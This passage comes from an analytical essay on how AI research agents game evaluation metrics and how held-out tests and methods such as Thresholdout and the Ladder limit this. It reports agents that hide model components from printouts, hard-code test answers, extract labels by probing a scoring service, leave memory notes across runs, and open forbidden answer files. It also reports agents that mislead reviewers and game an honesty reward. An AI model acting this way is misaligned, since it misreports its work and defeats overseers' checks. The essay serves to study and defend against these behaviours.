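where the second term comes from a random forest of 100 decision trees, which learns to correct the first. Only the ridge equation appears in the printout. The model passed 67% of the tests, and later Claude runs arrived at the same design with a different visible part.

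TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which Codex designed, has the highest held-out score of the ten, at 80%. It trains a large "teacher" model and a small "student" formula. It uses the teacher to make predictions for batches of inputs but shows the student in its printout.

The word "batches" points to a possible loophole. The evaluation code can measure accuracy on a whole table at once, while a reader's question usually concerns one or two inputs. If a model used the student for single inputs and the teacher for tables, the printout would be exactly right in the tests but would not describe the predictions that earned the accuracy score. It is unclear from the published description whether this model works that way.

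Even without such a split, the scoring is lenient towards hidden components, because the readability and accuracy scores come from different data. The reader's questions concern models fitted to artificial data, often with a simple linear rule. HingeEBM adds its hidden EBM only if enough of a pattern remains in the errors. On linear data almost none remains, so the printed equation is close to complete and the reader passes. Accuracy is measured on the 65 public data sets, where the relationships are often more complicated and the EBM can raise accuracy without affecting the readability score.

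Some of the tests can reveal the gap because they use curved or stepped rules, where a simplified equation should lead the reader to wrong answers. But a model that passes every linear test can fail many of these and still score well overall.

### When a simpler equation is a fair summary

Statisticians openly combined readable and unreadable parts before these agents did. *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* (Sani, Nabi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a model with one interpretable piece and one "uninterpretable residual piece". *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) uses a readable model for the effects of individual features and a black box for their interactions. In its human evaluation, people found PIE almost as easy to understand as a linear model with the same number of terms. Users who want complete transparency can drop the black box and predict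 with the readable part alone.

HingeEBM has much the same structure. Its printout is misleading because a reader cannot tell that the second part exists. A line such as "a hidden model adds corrections, typically of about 0.4" would make the printout a reasonable summary. It would also give the reader grounds to decline questions that need a precise answer. Declining would lower the score, so the metric gives an agent a reason to leave the warning out.

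*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) discloses the gap for each loan applicant's prediction. Its "interpretability ratio" runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the hidden part changes nothing. Predictions with a ratio of 0.9 or above count as fully interpretable, and those with a ratio below 0.7 count as driven by machine learning. The ratio is flawed because high predictions tend to look more interpretable even when the hidden part makes the same correction. For example, a correction of 0.05 is a much larger share of a predicted probability of 0.1 than of one of 0.6.

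How much the gap matters depends on the question. A bank can learn from an approximate equation which factors generally raise the risk of default. An applicant may not be able to learn from it why the bank refused them a loan, because the hidden part could have changed the decision. Interpretability research on language models often asks questions like the applicant's, since researchers may be looking for a rare exception to a model's usual behaviour.

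The metric would expose most of these cases if the evaluation code also turned the printed equation back into a program and measured its accuracy on the same 65 data sets. If the equation predicted nearly as well as the full model, the printout would be a fair summary. If it were much less accurate, the accuracy and readability scores would belong to different predictors, and the search would not have found one that was both accurate and readable. The equation printed by RidgeRFResid is a ridge regression, which was available before the search began.

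### Other readers

An agent could also have written printouts that suit only GPT-4o. To test this, Singh and colleagues had other language models repeat the tests on 41 models from one Claude run. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and at 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which received slightly different instructions. Scores varied little across random seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.03 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

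This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on one reader's quirks. It is weaker evidence against gaming, because all three readers see the same printout and any of them can copy an answer that appears in it.

The level of the scores did depend on the reader. A standard gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 53% with GPT-4o but only 15% with GPT-5.4. The EBM and TabPFN, a neural network for tables, fell to about zero with GPT-5.4. Singh and colleagues attribute many of these drops to guessing by GPT-4o, which sometimes answered when the printout lacked the necessary information and was occasionally right by chance, whereas GPT-5.4 declined to answer. Such lucky guesses are an example of the first of the two situations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, because the explanation did not contribute to the reader's success.

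Singh and colleagues then ran a whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader. Claude favoured linear models, small trees, and programs that choose a suitable model for each data set, instead of hinges and sums of small trees. The best of them scored 71% to 73% on the held-out tests, against 69% for ordinary linear regression. That is a lead of only about three to six tests out of 157, although some of the new models are also more accurate.

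Singh and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people find these models readable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on earlier findings that simulatability correlates with how useful people rate an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the evidence more fluently barely helped an LLM reader predict a model's answers, which suggests that such readers respond more to information than to style. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states in its subtitle that LLM simulators can bypass explanations. A language model can also work through a twenty-term equation that most people would give up on, so an agent that optimises for an LLM reader has less reason to keep its models short enough for people to follow.

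### Better data analysis with the new models

The best argument for the metric is that the models optimised for it were useful. Singh and colleagues gave the new models to four data-analysis agents and tested the agents on BLADE, a benchmark of research questions about 13 data sets, with reference analyses by human experts. An LLM judge scored each agent's reports for correctness, completeness and clarity. The table shows the average scores.

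| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Scores improved for 51 of the 52 combinations of agent and data set, and the other fell only from 7.9 to 7.7. Codex gained least, but it started with the highest score.

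Singh and colleagues tested whether the agents did better simply because the prompt drew their attention to readable models. They pointed the agents to two existing packages of such models instead of the new ones. The average score changed by less than 4% for both versions of Copilot and rose by just under 3% for Codex, so most of the improvement seems to come from the new models themselves.

Singh and colleagues also report a strong correlation between held-out interpretability scores and results on BLADE. This supports the metric as long as the agent cannot see the tests, but it doesn't support the development score, which the agents saw and some of them gamed.

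The size of the gains is uncertain because an LLM judged the reports. The judge could compare each report with the experts' analyses, and Singh and colleagues averaged nine evaluations for each data set, judging each of three agent runs three times. But averaging does not remove a consistent preference. If the judge favours reports that quote exact coefficients, models that print coefficients will raise the scores even when the analysis is no better.

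The coefficients clearly helped in one case, a data set about mortgage applications. HingeEBM's printout showed a small but non-zero effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6. The question was about the data, so an approximate equation could answer it well. The judge compared the report with the experts' conclusions about mortgages and had no reason to check whether the printed coefficient matched how HingeEBM makes its predictions.

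## Whether stronger agents game metrics more

In Singh and colleagues' search, the agent that most clearly wrote test answers into its models was Codex at its highest effort setting. This might suggest that stronger agents game metrics more, but "stronger" can mean several things. An agent may make more attempts, it may be more capable, or it may be more willing to use any route that raises its score. For a single run,

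$$P(\text{gaming}) = P(\text{finds an exploit}) \times P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{finds it}).$$

How often an agent games a metric depends on its chance of finding an exploit and on its disposition, which here means only how often it uses an exploit it has found. More attempts and more capability mainly raise the chance of finding one. Developers can easily limit attempts and may be able to change the disposition through training, but they usually want as much capability as they can get.

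### More attempts against an imperfect score

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when answers are optimised more strongly against an imperfect score. Collecting human ratings for every measurement would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers replaced people with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. This model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score as the truth and called it the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and optimised a language model's answers against a proxy.

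They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

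$R$ is the gold score relative to the starting model's average. The distance $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those the starting model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

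For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows slowly, from about 1.9 for 100 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. With a worse proxy, where $\beta = 0.3$, it comes at only about 43 answers, with a gold score of 0.83. Continuing to 1,400 answers would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score to 0.63.

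The researchers also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment. This is weak evidence about today's agents, because the researchers tried only two sizes and neither model could plan an exploit.

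The curves don't carry over directly to an agent that edits code. The best-of-$n$ formula assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution, whereas a research agent reads each score before making the next attempt. Distance is also a poor measure of how much a search has exploited a metric. Reinforcement learning covered far more distance than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, and the researchers point out that a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. For example, an extra line of code that prints the expected answer could raise the search score at once, without the gradual rise and fall that the curves describe.

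### Two agents in the same loop

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the same autoresearch loop. The task came from an app for memorising the Quran. A program must identify the verses in an error-prone speech-recognition transcript, then divide the transcript by verse. The score is not an interpretability metric, but the study shows how differently two agents can treat the same score.

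Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) had three runs each. Every run started from the same almost empty file, with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score was the sum of three error rates: naming the wrong verses, dividing the words wrongly, and failing to reject recordings with no recitation. Lower scores were better, and the starting file scored 2.0.

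All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with scores between 0.062 and 0.088. At that point Codex was modestly ahead, with scores between 0.026 and 0.044. Codex continued for up to 30 experiments and finished between 0.005 and 0.010.

Much of Codex's extra gain came from memorising answers. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the right verse for it. Memorising was easy because the evaluation script used the same 258 recordings every time and printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake. The instructions didn't forbid memorisation, but Claude explicitly refused to add special cases for single recordings.

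In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 recordings, stopped printing the correct answers, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex then memorised nothing. Its average held-out error on detecting and dividing verses was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude, although the researchers had expected Codex's programs to transfer badly. Codex's overall average was worse than Claude's only because one of its programs accepted one of the two held-out recordings that contained no recitation, which added 0.5 to that program's error score.

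The agent that had gamed the first metric therefore also wrote the better algorithm. In the second study, Codex kept tuning its programs to the training recordings, which apparently neither helped nor harmed their performance on the held-out recordings. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, the gold score fell when optimisation went too far.

The first study cannot fully separate willingness to game the metric from the number of attempts. Codex took its decisive lead after experiment 13, by which point Claude had stopped, and nobody knows whether Claude would have kept refusing special cases for another 17 experiments. Claude's restraint also had limits, as it twice saved unrequested notes in its long-term memory for "future runs", which could have passed information between runs that were supposed to be independent. A Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version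 history.

Askarbekuly and colleagues call the two patterns "generalizer" and "metric-maximizer", but apply these labels to the programs from this experiment, not to the agents in general. Codex memorised answers in only one of the two versions of the loop, which supports that caution.

### Anthropic's first automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has published two studies of "automated alignment researchers", teams of Claude agents that try to improve a score related to AI alignment. The agents did not optimise interpretability metrics in either study, although some of their methods used a model's activations.

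In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}},$$

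where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy that the strong student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which of two chat answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total and costing about $18,000.

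Wen and colleagues describe the test data as held out. The agents had no direct access to its labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. The 0.97 is therefore a search score in the sense used here, and the researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

Some agents gamed the score by trying many random seeds, keeping the luckiest model and using it to train the next. Others extracted labels from the scoring service. Each example had only two possible labels, so an agent could find the correct one by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up or down. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions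 and still gamed the score.

On two other tasks, the agents avoided the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In programming, they ran the candidate solutions to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment.

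The agents also found methods that worked on other tasks. Wen and colleagues took two methods developed on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and programming, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much weaker on programming.

The researchers then tested a method that had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78, this time on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not extract a good enough signal from the production model, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between answers. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the original gain came from gaming.

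### A second study with more safeguards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used a much stricter design. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each training method had to run in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

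The search score for each behaviour combined three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. This makes it hard to compensate for a failure on one benchmark with success on the others. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average.

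The other safeguards covered most of the tricks from April:

- The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test examples.
- The computer's operating system kept a held-out benchmark out of their reach.
- Any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions was disqualified.
- Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change once the results were in.
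- A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another check compared the code with the paper.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case, and audit results tended to improve as search scores rose. This is further evidence that an agent's search need not follow the falling part of the 2022 curves, at least over a couple of hundred attempts against a varied set of benchmarks. When the agents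 optimised only a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri provided both the search score and the final result, so the 65% is less well supported than the results for the small models.

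After the runs, an automated monitor searched the agents' work for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed everything the monitor flagged and judged that 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%, involved cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that noise would raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some trajectories fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

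This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 was less willing to cheat than Claude Opus 4.6. Wen and colleagues did not report a comparable rate, and the safeguards had removed many opportunities to cheat. The same model did the research and judged the suspected cheating, so the judge may have the same blind spots as the researcher. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or overfit the held-out data.

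Even at a cheating rate of 2.4%, a search of 150 attempts would contain between three and four cases on average, but someone who read ten of them at random would probably see none.

### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cheat when researchers deliberately give them the chance. Its ten categories range from mathematical research to board games. In most of them, the task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but a file or log points to an answer it is not supposed to use. An agent that finds the clue has not cheated yet, but opening the answer usually counts as cheating, even if the agent then decides not to use it.

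In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After a checker rejected seven designs, the model found where a colleague's submission was stored. It wrote that it should not look at the file, then opened it in the next command.

Overall rates varied widely among the nine current agents in the main comparison: 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1, 47% for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for Kimi K3, 72% for GPT-6 Sol, 75% for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 78% for Grok 4.7. Capability alone cannot explain this ranking, since Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the most capable models in the group and had by far the lowest rate.

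Phan and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a matched set of tasks, these found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models from the same two companies. They also cheated less often once they had found one. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as the cheating rates for five of them show:

| Model | Creative writing | Drawing contest | Protein design | Knowledge work | Software | Mean |
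|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 0% | 70% | 55% | 0% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 40% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A newer model can be either more or less likely to cheat than the one before it. Google's newer model cheated much more than its older one. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, which had an average cheating rate of 49% on the nine categories other than sycophancy. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol cheated much more than GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same mean rate as GPT-5, but cheated far less in creative writing and far more in protein design.

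The rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the task. When they added "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47% to 4%, although its capability had not changed. Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46% to 16%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. The rates also depend on the software through which a model uses its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

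CheatBench's main limitation as a guide to research loops is that honest work often cannot succeed in it. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences, the creative-writing grader rewards only text that closely matches the hidden answer, and every valid entry in the drawing contest stays in sixth place. The benchmark therefore mainly tests what agents do when honest attempts keep failing. In the August study, honest work raised the score steadily, which may be one reason why cheating was so much rarer there. An interpretability agent might be able to raise its metric honestly at first, but find this harder as the metric approaches a ceiling, which would bring it closer to the conditions in CheatBench.

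### Where the willingness comes from

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. If a faulty test accepts a program with the answers written into it, training makes the model more likely to write such programs. Phan and colleagues cite Anthropic research from August 2026 in which training in deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked outside systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards. This suggests that habits learned from flawed training tasks can extend to more serious behaviour.

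Blockchain.News' *Reinforcement Learning Drives Cheating 23x, Benchmark Finds* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, used exploits in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training. The report is second-hand, so it deserves little weight. Even if the figures are right, they do not show whether R1-Zero was more willing to use exploits or just better at finding them, because reinforcement learning also improves a model's reasoning.

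A model's capability and its willingness to game metrics may also reinforce each other. A more capable model will find more of the faults in its training environments and receive more rewards for exploiting them, which may make it more willing to look for others. Capability would then increase gaming indirectly, unless developers fixed the faults at least as fast as their models learned to exploit them.

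Training against cheating can go wrong in the same way. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back one training run after the agents learned to game an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The agents had also begun to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned.

### Opportunity against willingness

Gaming may grow with capability, because a more capable agent can find exploits that a weaker one would miss. The older models in CheatBench did find fewer clues. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a study that made common benchmarks impossible to pass honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. But Phan and colleagues caution that an agent may think it is supposed to repair an obviously broken test, so not every such case is clearly cheating.

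In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Because all five were strong, the result doesn't help to compare strong agents with weak ones.

The opposing view is that developers can train models not to use the exploits they find. Claude Opus 5.5 is the best example, and its low score on CheatBench makes it hard to argue that more capable agents must game more. But the score alone doesn't show why the model cheats less. Anthropic may have made it more honest in general, or it may have learned to avoid what looks like a planted temptation.

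Phan and colleagues looked for signs that agents had recognised the test. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for the others. Recognising the test was therefore not associated with better behaviour overall, but these figures pool many models, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI reports that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A benchmark like CheatBench may therefore rank models correctly even if its percentages do not apply outside the test.

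The two views concern different factors in the formula at the start of this section, so both can be right. Suppose a weak agent finds an exploit in 20% of runs and uses it 90% of the time, so that it games the metric in 18% of runs. A stronger successor that finds an exploit in 90% of runs but uses it only 10% of the time games the metric in 9%. If a change of prompt or software raised that 10% to 50%, the successor would game the metric in 45% of runs, while the weak agent could never exceed 20%. The more capable an agent is, the more its gaming rate depends on its willingness to use exploits, and one added sentence changed GPT-6 Astra's willingness a great deal. Such a sentence is not a dependable safeguard, since Singh and colleagues' agents printed the test answers despite being explicitly forbidden to.

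The available comparisons cannot separate the effects of capability, training and number of attempts. Successive models differ in all their training, and rival agents also differ in their software and in how long they keep trying. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model, one in flawed environments and the other in repaired versions. Both would then optimise an interpretability metric with known ground truth and a planted exploit, under several limits on the number of attempts. The researchers would need to record when each copy found the exploit and whether it used it.

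## Held-out metrics

A held-out metric gives researchers a second score to compare with the agent's search score, from tests that the agent had no chance to fit. It does not stop the agent from gaming the search score, but if only the search score rises, researchers know that something has gone wrong. How much they can learn from the comparison depends on what they withhold, who runs the tests and when, and how much the agent learns about the results.

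### What to withhold

The options below run from the least revealing to the most, assuming that each one also uses new test items.

| What researchers withhold | What this can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Memorised answers | Tricks that work on the whole data set |
| Other data sets or scenarios | Tricks that suit one data set | Settings that suit one model |
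| Other models | Settings that suit one model | Flaws in the metric |
| A different kind of metric | Gains that appear only on the search metric | Flaws that both metrics share |

Singh and colleagues withheld test items, and the 157 new tests revealed that some models had recited answers to the 43 development tests. Zhong and colleagues withheld scenarios by testing Pando's car-purchase agent on films and policy violations.

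*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) runs a causal test only after the agent has answered. In each of 20 tasks, an agent investigates an SAE and submits the number of one feature. The evaluation code then measures how strongly this feature activates on a fixed set of texts. It also strengthens the feature while the model writes, and GPT-4o rates the output alongside a normal output and a random control, all unlabelled. A feature that activates on the right words but doesn't affect the model's writing should do badly on the causal test.

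### Who runs the tests and what the agent learns

Agents can misjudge their own work even when they are not gaming a metric. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents built models and submitted them to an outside evaluation. One agent's model scored well in the agent's own validation but almost completely failed the outside evaluation.

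*SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write control programs for robots, separates the agent from the judge. The agent works in its own container and can practise freely from some starting positions. During development, the judge scores the agent's programs from other positions and reports the results to the agent. The judge uses a final set of positions once, at the end. Only the score on this final set counts as held-out here, because the agent can respond to all the others.

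Some systems fall in between. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, the agent explores ideas using only a development score, but a new version becomes the current best only if it also improves on the test set. Each acceptance or rejection therefore gives the agent a little information about the test set, and later work starts from the version that passed.

The amount of information in feedback depends on its form. With 157 pass-or-fail tests, a list of individual results contains up to 157 bits. The total score can take 158 values, so it contains at most 7.3 bits. Feedback on only whether the model beat a target contains one bit.

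### Choosing among hundreds of candidates

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 0.7. If the tests are independent, the standard error of its score on $n$ tests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}},$$

which is about 0.07 for 43 tests and 0.037 for 157. Even on the larger set, the score could easily be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.77. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,100 tests. Tests that ask similar questions about the same model are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

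If an agent builds 500 models that all have a true pass rate of 0.7, and luck affects each one independently, the best score on 43 tests will be about 0.89. Researchers who then run only the winner on the 157 held-out tests should expect a score near 0.70, which would show that the higher score was due to luck. But if they run all 500 models on the held-out tests and report the highest score, they should expect about 0.81, which is 11 points too high because they used the held-out tests for selection. In practice the models would resemble one another and share some of their luck, so the inflation would be smaller.

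Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, give the standard bound for candidates that someone has fixed before seeing any results. With $k$ candidates and $n$ tests, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 95% confidence, every score is therefore within $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$ of the truth. For 157 tests, this margin is 11 percentage points for one candidate and 18 for 500. The margin grows slowly because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, so a moderately large held-out set is enough to evaluate many candidates, as long as nobody uses the scores to design new candidates.

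### Why a held-out set wears out

The bound no longer applies once earlier results influence later candidates. Suppose the 157 tests are yes-or-no questions and an agent knows nothing about the answers. It submits 500 lists of random guesses and receives a score for each. The best list will get about 62% right. If the agent then answers each question by majority vote among the roughly 250 lists that scored above half, it will get about 84% right on the same questions but only 50% on new ones.

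The error of 34 points is almost twice the bound for fixed candidates, although the agent submitted only 501 lists. Each list that scored above half was slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question, and the vote added up these small advantages. An autoresearch loop does something similar when it combines every change that raised the score a little.

Blum and Hardt point out that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply $\sqrt{k}$ by ten, but would increase the error margin for candidates fixed in advance by only about a quarter.

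This can happen without any intention to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who follows a common procedure. The data had 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out sets and was large enough in both. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set. The analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes, so it could not reveal the overfitting.

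Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit the damage by counting the bits of feedback an agent receives. If all the feedback so far fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ different sets of results the agent could have received. The probability of a misleading score is then at most $2^b$ times what it would be without feedback. With 10,000 tests, the chance that a fixed candidate's score is wrong by more than three percentage points is at most about 3 in 100 million. Twenty bits of feedback raise this bound to about 3%. Twenty bits are enough for 20 pass-or-fail answers, but for only one full score, which can contain 13 bits. With 157 tests, the bound cannot guarantee an error below ten points at 95% confidence, even without feedback.

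Feedback carries fewer bits when nearly every answer is the same. A sequence of 500 yes-or-no answers can carry 500 bits, but if at most three of them are "no", only about 21 million sequences are possible, which is about 24 bits. Thresholdout and the Ladder use this fact by giving the agent new information only when something unusual happens.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who can see the training data but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. In a research loop, the development tests would take the place of the training data. The researchers choose a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, which limits how many times the algorithm will correct an overfitted result. It then works as follows:

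1. Add random noise to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. When the agent asks about a candidate, calculate its average score on the development tests and on the held-out tests.
3. Add fresh noise to the working threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than this, return the development average.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out average with noise added, reduce $B$ by one and draw new noise for the working threshold.
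5. Once $B$ reaches zero, stop answering.

All the noise comes from Laplace distributions centred at zero, with scale $2\sigma$ for the working threshold, $4\sigma$ for each comparison and $\sigma$ for the returned average. The paper's introduction describes the noisy answer as the training average plus noise, but the algorithm and the proof use the held-out average.

Suppose $T$ is 0.04 and a model passes 80% of the development tests. If it passes 78% of the held-out tests, the agent will usually get back 0.80, the development score it already had. If it passes 65%, the agent gets a noisy score such as 0.66, and the budget falls by one. The noise keeps any single held-out test from having much influence on the answer, so the agent cannot work out individual results by making small changes and querying again, which is how agents extracted labels in Wen and colleagues' study.

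In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants are so large that the theorem requires about 65 million held-out examples to answer 500 questions, with ten corrections, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived an explicit error bound, but at 95% confidence that bound cannot fall below about 4.5 times $T$, which is 18 percentage points when $T$ is 0.04.

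Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings from their proof for direct use. With $T$ at 0.04 and only 10,000 held-out examples, Thresholdout prevented overfitting in their simulation. In another version, 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout can therefore work with far less data than the theorem requires, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

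Thresholdout also works best when the development and held-out tests are equally difficult. In Singh and colleagues' search, some of the held-out tests were much harder, so Thresholdout would have treated the gap in scores as overfitting and used its budget on models that had not memorised anything.

### The Ladder

The Ladder needs no development score. Blum and Hardt designed it to report only the best result so far, and it has a single setting, the step size $\eta$. They describe it for error rates, but for a pass rate it works like this:

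1. Score each new candidate on the held-out tests.
2. If it beats the current record by more than $\eta$, round its score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, report it and make it the new record.
3. If it does not, report the old record again.

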